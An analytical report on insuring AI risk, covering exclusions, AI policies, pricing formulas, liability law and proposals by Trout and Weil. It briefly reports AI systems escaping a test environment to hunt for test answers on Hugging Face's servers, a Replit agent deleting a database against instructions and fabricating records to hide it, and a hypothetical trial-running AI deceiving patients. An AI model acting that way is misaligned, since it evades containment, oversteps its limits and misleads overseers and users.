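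The phrase "arising out of" is also ambiguous. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for ideas for a shelf bracket, changes one of them, then tests and approves the design. The company sells the brackets, and one breaks and injures a customer. On a broad reading, the injury arose out of generative AI, because the bracket would have had a different shape without the chatbot. On a narrow reading, it arose from a design that a person tested and approved. The New Jersey courts read Merck's war exclusion narrowly, but courts may read the new AI clauses more broadly because these explicitly name the risk they exclude.

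Berkley's wording goes further. CSIS reports that it excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation could be enough to lose the cover. McGinnis Lochridge explains that in Texas, an insurer's duty to defend a customer depends on what the lawsuit alleges, not on what happened. A claimant who mentioned AI in passing could therefore leave the defendant without an insurer. Claimants who hope to collect insurance money would want to avoid that, so their lawyers may begin to leave AI out of complaints, which would make the record of AI losses even thinner.

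The broker Marsh objected to broad AI exclusions in October 2026. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often a new version of an old danger, and that nobody will be able to separate its part in a loss from other causes. Marsh wants insurers not to exclude those risks. Studer thought other AI risks did expose gaps in existing products, and he was unsure whether any were entirely new.

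Marsh makes money by finding cover for clients, so you would expect it to complain, but its point about causes is a good one. When insurers excluded reactor accidents in 1958, there was little doubt about what a reactor was or whether one had leaked. A company may use AI in nearly everything it does, in which case an exclusion for losses arising out of AI could remove much of the cover it thought it had bought.

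Trout and colleagues nevertheless call exclusions prudent. They argue that employees can be tricked too, but a change to one AI model reaches every company that uses it, while nobody updates all employees at once. They regard exclusions as a first step towards separate policies that charge for covering AI. AIUC and Munich Re would both gain from such policies. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects customers to buy back the cover they lose.

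### Policies that name AI

Some insurers have added AI wording to existing policies, and others sell separate AI policies. The table combines details from CSIS, Trout and colleagues and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

| Seller and start | What it covers | Limits, conditions and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure), 2018 | An AI system's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target | Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it |
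| AXA XL, October 2024 | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Added to a cyber policy, for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Armilla, 2025 | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million; repeated assessments of the model |
| Testudo, January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI, such as copyright and injury claims | Claims-made; for medium-sized and large companies |
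| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million; AIUC also certifies agents, with tests every quarter |
| CFC, June 2026 | AI wording in seven existing products | |

In China the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, portrait or reputation.

PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. If the most expensive policies are also the largest, their annual premiums are very roughly 0.6% to 1% of the limit. The highest quote for nuclear insurance in 1959 was 0.6%.

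The tests vary widely in rigour. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI. Questions designed for cyber insurance may be little help, since Hinton reports a finding that standard cyber controls had made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources. To keep its certificate, an agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests. The widely used management standard ISO 42001, from an international body unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, requires reliability tests but sets no pass mark. Trout and colleagues make this comparison themselves and disclose the conflict of interest.

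AI insurance may exclude the losses that customers fear most. AXA XL's AI cover does not protect a company that only uses an outside service such as ChatGPT. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one of their models could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including its false statements. They admit that without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own set-up was at fault. A company that buys AI insurance could still face the dispute over what caused a loss that Marsh wants to avoid.

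Demand looks strong in surveys. The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, asked 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But this interest may not lead to purchases, since Marsh's pandemic policy also attracted interest before COVID-19 but found no buyers.

### A price without claims

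Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim. Probability is the chance of a claim per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the kind of business. The accumulation factor accounts for a single fault affecting many customers at once.

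Take a bank whose voice agent handles a million calls a year. Suppose one call in 100,000 leads to a claim and a claim costs $5,000, so the expected loss is $50,000. Good safeguards multiply it by 0.8, banking by 1.5 and accumulation by 1.25, which gives $75,000. With a margin of 25%, the premium is $100,000. (The margin in this example has to pay the insurer's expenses too.)

Without a record of claims, the insurer would estimate the probability in a new way, by running the agent through realistic tasks and counting its failures. It would also pay experts to attack the agent to find out how bad a failure could be. These tests examine the system the customer uses now, whereas claims come from systems that other companies used in the past.

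But not every failure found in a test would lead to a claim. In the example, the voice agent gives harmful advice in one call out of 1,000, and one in 100 of those harmful answers is assumed to lead to a claim. If one in ten did, the correct premium would be $1 million. Asbestos insurers made this kind of error when they misjudged how many sick people would sue. Laboratory tests of an AI agent cannot show what share of harmful answers will lead to claims. The accumulation factor is also largely a guess, and Trout and colleagues say it is the greatest source of uncertainty.

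### Losses from $600 to $1.5 billion

Lawsuits are arriving faster than claims on insurers. Consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, according to an estimate by Wolfe Research that CSIS cites. Some of the best-known cases are:

| Case | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | 812 Canadian dollars (about US$600) | The airline had to pay |
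| Fraudsters used AI-generated likenesses of executives to deceive staff at the engineering firm Arup | $25 million | Arup lost the money |
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over false statements in its AI search summaries | At least $110 million | Amount claimed, not awarded |
| Authors sued Anthropic over the use of their books | $1.5 billion | Settled |

The Arup, Anthropic, Air Canada and Google cases involve three different risks, which an insurer could price separately, though it would have very few cases of each. The Arup case was a fraud of a kind that crime insurance covers, and the Anthropic settlement concerned how a developer obtained and used books. Only the Air Canada and Google cases are about AI making false statements to the public. CSIS treats the cases as one kind of failure, with losses that range over six orders of magnitude, and overstates the difficulty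 when it concludes that any premium is a guess.

Insurers may have worried most about a case that did little damage. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had been moving through its systems for about four days. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing models' hacking ability with their safeguards off, and the models had escaped the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's computers.

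It is unclear which policy would pay for such a break-in. Coverage under some cyber and technology policies depends on what a "user" did. If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, an agent that acts on its own may fall outside that definition. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the episode.

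### How the largest developers are insured

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build the leading models. He said insurers could not afford one developer's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

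Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. It could afford to, with $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That month, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing warns a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

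Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the parent's shareholders still bear any loss it keeps.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's are comparable. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a model and a faulty answer costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The remaining $4.8 million falls on its own insurance, or on the company if that insurance excludes AI. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against infringement claims.

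### Why a loss record from older models counts for less

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task to measure its length, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half of the time. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

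At that rate, the length of the tasks that models can do grows tenfold during a one-year policy. A customer who upgrades its models as they come out will end the year with a very different system from the one the underwriter assessed. If a lawsuit takes two years to settle, the newest models at settlement can do tasks about 100 times as long as the models available when the harm occurred could.

An insurer that received 100 AI claims a month, far more than any is likely to receive now, would reach full credibility after eleven months under the 1,082-claim rule. But if it halved the weight of each claim every 3.6 months, because older claims describe less capable systems, its record would never count for more than about 570 claims, and Z would never rise above 0.73. If the weight halved only once a year, the record would reach full credibility in about 16 months.

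Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the risk changes, which METR does not measure. Its trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, though the task lengths were much less certain. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures on real work inside two developers. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. If most customers use AI for messy, ordinary work, their risk may change more slowly than the trend suggests, and old claims would stay useful for longer.

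AI losses also seem to be getting less frequent per use but larger. Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst cases have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer that relied on claims from 2023 would probably expect too many losses and allow too little for very large ones.

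New abilities also bring new kinds of loss. Air Canada's chatbot could mislead a passenger, but it could not delete a database, as a coding agent from the software company Replit did in 2025. Users had told the agent to stop making changes, and after the deletion it invented about 4,000 records to hide the damage. Insurers could not have predicted this loss from chatbot claims, however many they had, and cyber insurers had the same problem with ransomware.

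Testing can replace some of the missing loss experience, but only if underwriters have access to the models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model is skilled at finding software flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, together with public tests that the best models now pass easily, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". AI is also making cyber insurers' own records out of date. Gallagher Re estimated that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

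### Four dates, so far

1. First credible warning: 2023, when companies were putting chatbots in front of customers and copyright owners had begun to sue developers. Munich Re had been insuring the performance of AI systems since 2018, so at least one insurer had thought about their failures earlier.
2. First large loss: 2025, Anthropic's settlement, which did not fall on insurers. Doyle's remark about limited claims suggests that insurers had not had a comparable loss by October 2026.
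3. First change in price or terms: June 2024, going by the number on Berkley's exclusion. ISO's standard forms followed in January 2026.
4. First run of years in which premiums covered losses: unknown. Insurers do not report AI premiums and losses separately. Trout and colleagues want regulators to require it, as they have for cyber insurance since 2015.

The first exclusion came about a year after the warning, before any large insured loss. The nuclear and virus exclusions also came before the losses, but most policies had them by the time the losses happened. AI exclusions were still optional in December 2026, and if the estimate for March is right, insurers were carrying nearly all of their AI-agent risk without having charged for it.

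## Whether markets can discipline AI developers: the arguments of 2024 to 2026

Insurers have barely begun to price AI, but several lawyers want governments to rely on them to make it safer. Their proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lawyers argue that a developer liable for the harm it caused would buy insurance, and that the insurer would make the developer be careful because it would have to pay the claims.

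This argument rests on five premises:

1. The law makes developers pay for the harm they cause.
2. Developers or their insurers have enough money to pay.
3. Insurers can estimate how likely the harm is and what it would cost.
4. Premiums, or the conditions of cover, depend on how safely a developer works.
5. Insurers correct their prices and terms before the worst loss happens.

A developer that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure, so insurance alone probably cannot make it bear the costs it imposes, as the Institute for Law & AI argued in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

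### What the law makes developers pay for

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes four routes by which victims might hold someone liable under American law for harm done by AI. Negligence covers carelessness. Products liability covers defective products, even if the seller was careful. A third rule makes people liable for harm from abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Employers are also liable for harm their employees do at work, and courts might extend this rule to companies that use AI agents.

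Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence is the only claim clearly available against AI developers today. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that a victim has to prove that the developer left out a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. When the driver of a large car runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. If the developer ran the usual tests and a criminal then bypassed the safeguards to carry out an enormous scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The criminal would owe the damages but could seldom pay them.

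Another difficulty for customers is that software makers can still disclaim liability by contract, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Courts stopped makers of physical goods from doing so in the twentieth century.

Legislators have recently moved away from liability. California's S.B. 1047 would have made developers more clearly responsible for some catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed its successor, S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report their models' risks and the safeguards they use. The maximum penalty is $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The cap applies only to the state's penalties, so victims can still sue under ordinary law. In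 Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger, so that developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they followed best practice. He argues that best practice may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a narrower rule copied from nuclear power. For events that cause a catastrophic loss, or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable up to a cap, without proof of fault. Developers would have to carry insurance.

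Trout and Weil differ mainly over the liability cap. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. Weil replies that the nuclear cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Trout's best answer is that bankruptcy already limits what anyone can collect, so a legal cap well above a developer's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, puts more money at stake than ordinary law does. This is right if the cap exceeds what the developer could pay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so a cap in the low billions would now protect it from damages it could afford.

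If developers were liable without fault for everyday injuries, their insurers would often pay for harm that victims' health insurance already covers, and customers would pay for both policies. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that people would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded this extra cost.

Some harms would fall outside all of these rules. Nobody could easily sue if AI-written falsehoods swayed an election, and liability could push developers to move abroad, as Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*. Even a small case can be hard to bring across borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the case raised questions about which country's law applied, according to Tran (2026) in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

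Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators act, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants regulation built around it. The premise that developers pay for harm is partly true today. A company whose chatbot misleads a customer may have to pay, but a developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime probably will not. Insurers that price their cover for today's law also risk losses if the law changes, as asbestos insurers found when courts changed their approach and held the insurers' customers liable.

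### How large a bill a developer could pay

In a 2024 paper, Trout's first reason for compulsory insurance was that developers are partly judgment-proof against a catastrophe. In December 2025, Trout concluded that this was not the main problem, and called the conclusion surprising.

He had asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion, which he thought was about the most any company could insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between in mid-2025. OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and both would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have pulled out instead. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion six times over.

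But $20 billion is what insurers can cover, and AI could do far more damage. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is nearly 13 times the capital of all American property and casualty insurers, and Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 1% of it. Developers may therefore be able to pay for a bad accident but not for a catastrophe.

Trout thinks other pressures distort developers' decisions more than a lack of money to cover an accident does. Developers are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals, and an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would hurt all of them, so each has a reason to let the others spend. The company that races hardest may also most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Trout does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon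 Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

This is only an intuition, but if it is right, it also weakens the case for insurance, because people who would ignore an $80 billion reserve are unlikely to change course to save part of a premium.

### Can insurers estimate the risk?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a historian of cyber insurance, use that market to make the strongest case against relying on insurers. Schwarcz had already questioned, with Kenneth Abraham, whether insurance improves safety. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies did not have to report most cyber attacks, so insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost. The attackers then changed their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. If a criminal uses AI to find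 a software flaw and write an attack, the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved. But they think insurers may learn to predict visible, frequent accidents well, such as self-driving car crashes.

Trout (2026) replied to them directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He says that every new danger lacks a loss record, and that AI is easier to study than reactors were because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. AI accidents may also involve fewer enemies who adapt to each defence, unless the AI systems themselves scheme against their developers. Cyber insurers have also improved, and many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

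His most striking evidence comes from nuclear power. He writes that in the 1970s insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The accuracy of the insurers' figure depends on what counts as serious. If only a partial meltdown counts, one such accident among 95 reactors running for 40 years gives a rate of about 1 in 3,800, and the insurers' estimate was further off than the government's, though it erred toward caution. The insurers may have been close if lesser accidents also count. But the insurance pools' representatives admitted in 1980 that they had no actuarial basis for such judgments, so the figure may have been only a good guess.

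Trout also argues that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know they are covering it, even if they are very uncertain about it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 without much trouble, while some property insurers had not realised they were exposed. He likewise attributes the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 to an unforeseen side effect of the pandemic. But cyber claims had become much more frequent before the pandemic, and their frequency hardly rose in 2020. The pandemic may have made attacks more expensive, but insurers also misjudged a danger they knew they were covering, because it had changed. They are likely to make the same kind of error with AI.

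*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) offers a practical way to insure AI developers as their models change. An insurer would cover the developer's whole business for a year, rather than a particular model, and would reassess it after a large new training run or a decision to make a model publicly downloadable. Workers' compensation insurers similarly estimate an employer's payroll first and correct the premium at the end of the year. Weil adds that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact odds to set a price it will stand behind. It would charge more where the evidence is thin, so a developer could reduce its premium by letting outsiders examine its models.

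That works only if customers accept the higher price. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, many times the usual rate for cyber insurance. He expects few insurers, if any, to sell much more than $500 million of coverage.

### Would a careful developer pay less?

A good estimate of the total risk improves safety only if careful developers get better terms than careless ones. Cyber insurers have often failed to reward careful customers in this way. They relied on long questionnaires that missed how customers had set up their security, then set most premiums by revenue and industry. Brokers and customers pressed them to keep the checks light. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that companies had little financial reason to spend more on security. There is less agreement about which safeguards work for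 AI than for cybersecurity, so an AI insurer might require the wrong ones.

Trout accepts that pricing individual developers' risk will be difficult, but he argues that crude premiums would still help. In his view, a premium that rises with a company's size would make growth more expensive, so developers would release models less widely or less quickly. This effect would probably be weak, judging by rough figures. Cover of $2 billion at 10% a year would cost $200 million, or about 0.15% of what Anthropic had on hand. If a careful rival of the same size pays the same premium, the premium also gives neither company an incentive to be safer.

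Insurers could influence AI developers more through conditions of cover than through prices, as they did when their conditions helped spread multi-factor authentication. If the law required developers to carry insurance in order to operate, an insurer that refused to cover one would in effect shut it down. This power would come from the legal requirement rather than from the market.

Weil wants to use this power in place of independent verification organisations, private firms that would certify developers as safe under several American proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five certifiers. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial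 crisis. A strict certifier would lose customers to a lenient one, whereas an insurer that wrongly passed a developer would have to pay the claims.

He supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and this still works because a faulty toaster might burn the person who bought it. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm people other than the developers' customers, so those customers have less reason to insist on safety.

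Weil is right that an insurer has more to lose than a certifier, but insurers with little to lose from bankruptcy also seem to have been lenient, as in American general liability insurance in the early 1980s. An insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt has the same reason as a paid certifier to be lenient about catastrophes. Weil accepts this, and for extreme risks he would make insurers publish their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight.

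### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout's December 2025 article compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance. In the version he rejects, many companies must carry perhaps $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims to learn the right price. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which would put no outside pressure on them.

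Trout prefers a version in which only the few companies at the frontier would have to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes alone. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, as ordinary ones usually do. A developer could not use a captive, an insurer that it owns itself, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such cover, so Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. It would return surplus premiums to them and could borrow their engineers to assess one another's models. If the developers failed to agree on a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

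A mutual answers several objections because it has expertise that outside insurers lack and keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. Trout points to the nuclear utilities' mutual, NEIL, as a precedent, and Schwarcz and Abraham also accepted in earlier work that mutuals can reduce losses. But the utilities compete less fiercely than AI developers do, and they insure about 95 reactors. Suppose that five developers each paid $200 million a year into a mutual. A $2 billion claim would use up two years of premiums, and a $20 billion claim would use up twenty. If the developers built models in similar ways, one flaw could bring claims against several of them at once.

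Schwarcz and Wolff would first require companies to report AI incidents and safeguards, as California has begun to do, because insurers and governments both need the data. Trout agrees with this first step.

### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Insurers have sometimes corrected their terms before a catastrophe, mostly by excluding the risk, as they did with reactor accidents and viruses. They had not done so for terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Afterward they quickly limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required this cover before they would lend, so major building projects stopped until the government stepped in. Trout proposes that governments require insurers to work through hypothetical AI disasters so that they notice the danger earlier, but he admits that insurers would respond by writing more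 exclusions.

Courts face a similar problem of timing. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic told California legislators that it preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules beforehand. Weil replied that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that even a smaller catastrophe would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid for the harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages (sums a court adds to the victim's actual loss) in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

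His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, unable to recruit enough patients honestly, deceives people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. Nobody intended the deception, and a system that deceives patients might do something far worse if it had the chance, so the court would also make the company pay damages for that risk.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula:

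S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive damages one victim receives. N is the expected cost of the catastrophe (its probability multiplied by the harm). CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer should have expected from accidents small enough for courts to handle. E is elasticity, which measures how closely an accident is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the accident also halve the chance of the catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for this victim's accident, and EA is the average for all such accidents.

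Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The calculation has four steps:

1. The expected cost of the accident, CT, is $10 million ÷ 1,000 = $10,000.
2. The expected cost of the catastrophe, N, is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million, or a thousand times as much.
3. The victim's loss, CP, is $10 million, so CP / CT is 1,000. There is only one kind of accident, so EP / EA is 1.
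4. The punitive damages are $10 million × 1,000 × 1 = $10 billion.

The developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying this $10 billion, so it expects to pay $10 million, the expected cost of the catastrophe. If it halves the chance of the accident but does nothing about the catastrophe, CT falls to $5,000 and the punitive damages double to $20 billion. The developer still expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, so it saves only $5,000. To save millions, it has to make the catastrophe less likely, which is what Weil wants.

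The formula has a gap, which Weil acknowledges. If the developer eliminates the accident entirely, no one sues and the developer pays nothing, however likely the catastrophe still is. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts that companies might remove the warning signs without removing much of the danger, and responds that courts should give heavy weight to elasticity. That would direct the largest awards to the most revealing accidents, but it has no effect when the accident no longer happens or the developer hides it.

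Courts would also have to be careful how they estimate CT. Weil defines it as the loss expected beforehand, but also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In this example the expected loss is $10,000 and the actual harm is $10 million. If a court used the actual harm, the punitive damages would be only $10 million, a thousandth of what they should be.

### Who could pay $10 billion?

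In the example, the punitive damages equal the cost of the catastrophe divided by the expected number of accidents per catastrophe, so the damages vary greatly with that number.

| Chance of the $10 million accident | Chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe | Accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | $10 billion |
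| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 | $1 trillion |

The largest technology companies and Anthropic could pay $10 billion. A small developer could not, and would be as judgment-proof after the accident as after the catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which is 3% of that amount. No company could pay $1 trillion. Weil acknowledges that his proposal fails if warning accidents are rare. If there are 1,000 of them for each catastrophe, punitive damages can reflect harm 1,000 times greater than the largest insurable loss, but if there are ten, the damages can reflect harm only ten times greater.

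Insurance would be expensive even at $10 billion. An insurer certain of the odds would expect to pay about $10 million. But if it had to hold the whole $10 billion in reserve, as an insurer of pandemic losses would, the capital could cost another $800 million a year at 8%. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to take on some of these near-miss damages, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not let companies insure against punitive damages.

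A 2003 US Supreme Court ruling is another obstacle. The Court said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the victim's loss, and here they are 1,000 times that loss.

The jury would also have to estimate N, using only what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. Weil suggests testing whether a model could carry out particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to try. He expects experts to give a range of answers. The nuclear experts of 1957 gave odds that differed by a factor of 10,000. The same spread here would put the award anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion (the table's first and third rows). A developer that cannot tell where in that range its award would fall will struggle to decide how much to spend on safety.

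### Bonds, backstops and shared bills

Other proposals would raise more money to cover a catastrophe instead of charging for the risk in advance. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, think insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. They do not expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst cases, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems. For those, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds.

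Investors who buy a catastrophe bond lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is set aside beforehand, the payout doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay. Many investors like these bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little effect on their other investments, but an AI catastrophe might bring down share prices too. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover as they did in 2001.

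Weil suggests that every frontier developer should owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American reactor owners do for nuclear accidents. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals. Sharing liability would also make more money available for compensation, though five developers with $100 billion each could cover only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

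The remaining option is a government backstop, which could weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but its owners can lose only $100 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $20 billion and promised to pay the rest without charging a premium, the owners' expected loss would fall to $2 million. The backstop would protect victims but cut the developer's financial incentive to be careful by four-fifths. For a developer worth only $20 billion, the same backstop would hardly change the incentive, because its owners could never have lost more than that.

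The government could charge the developer for the promise. In this example, a fee of $48 million a year would bring the developer's expected cost up to the full $50 million. Trout likes this idea because the fee would work as a tax on risk, even for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. But a flat fee does not reward safety, and setting one that varied with the danger would require knowing the odds. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help, but admits they need much more work. Tran asks why the public should underwrite private companies' risks when AI, unlike vaccination, does not clearly benefit everyone.

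### Everyday harm and catastrophe

The five premises may hold reasonably well for everyday harm. A company whose chatbot misstates a price or whose agent deletes a customer's files can usually afford the damages. Insurers see enough of these failures to count them, can test for many of them beforehand, and can correct a wrong price at the next renewal. The law is still unsettled and prices are crude, but both could improve with time.

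Trout finds, however, that insurers can add least to safety where chatbots invent facts, because customers already dislike such errors and developers compete to fix them. Developers have the weakest incentives to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders, since they gain little by being safer than their rivals. In these cases, developers also cannot pay for the damage, insurers have no record of past losses, and the first large loss may be the worst.

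Weil answers that the same precautions often reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would do both. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, as the gravest scenarios would. An insurer that had to pay for that break-in would have good reason to demand better containment.

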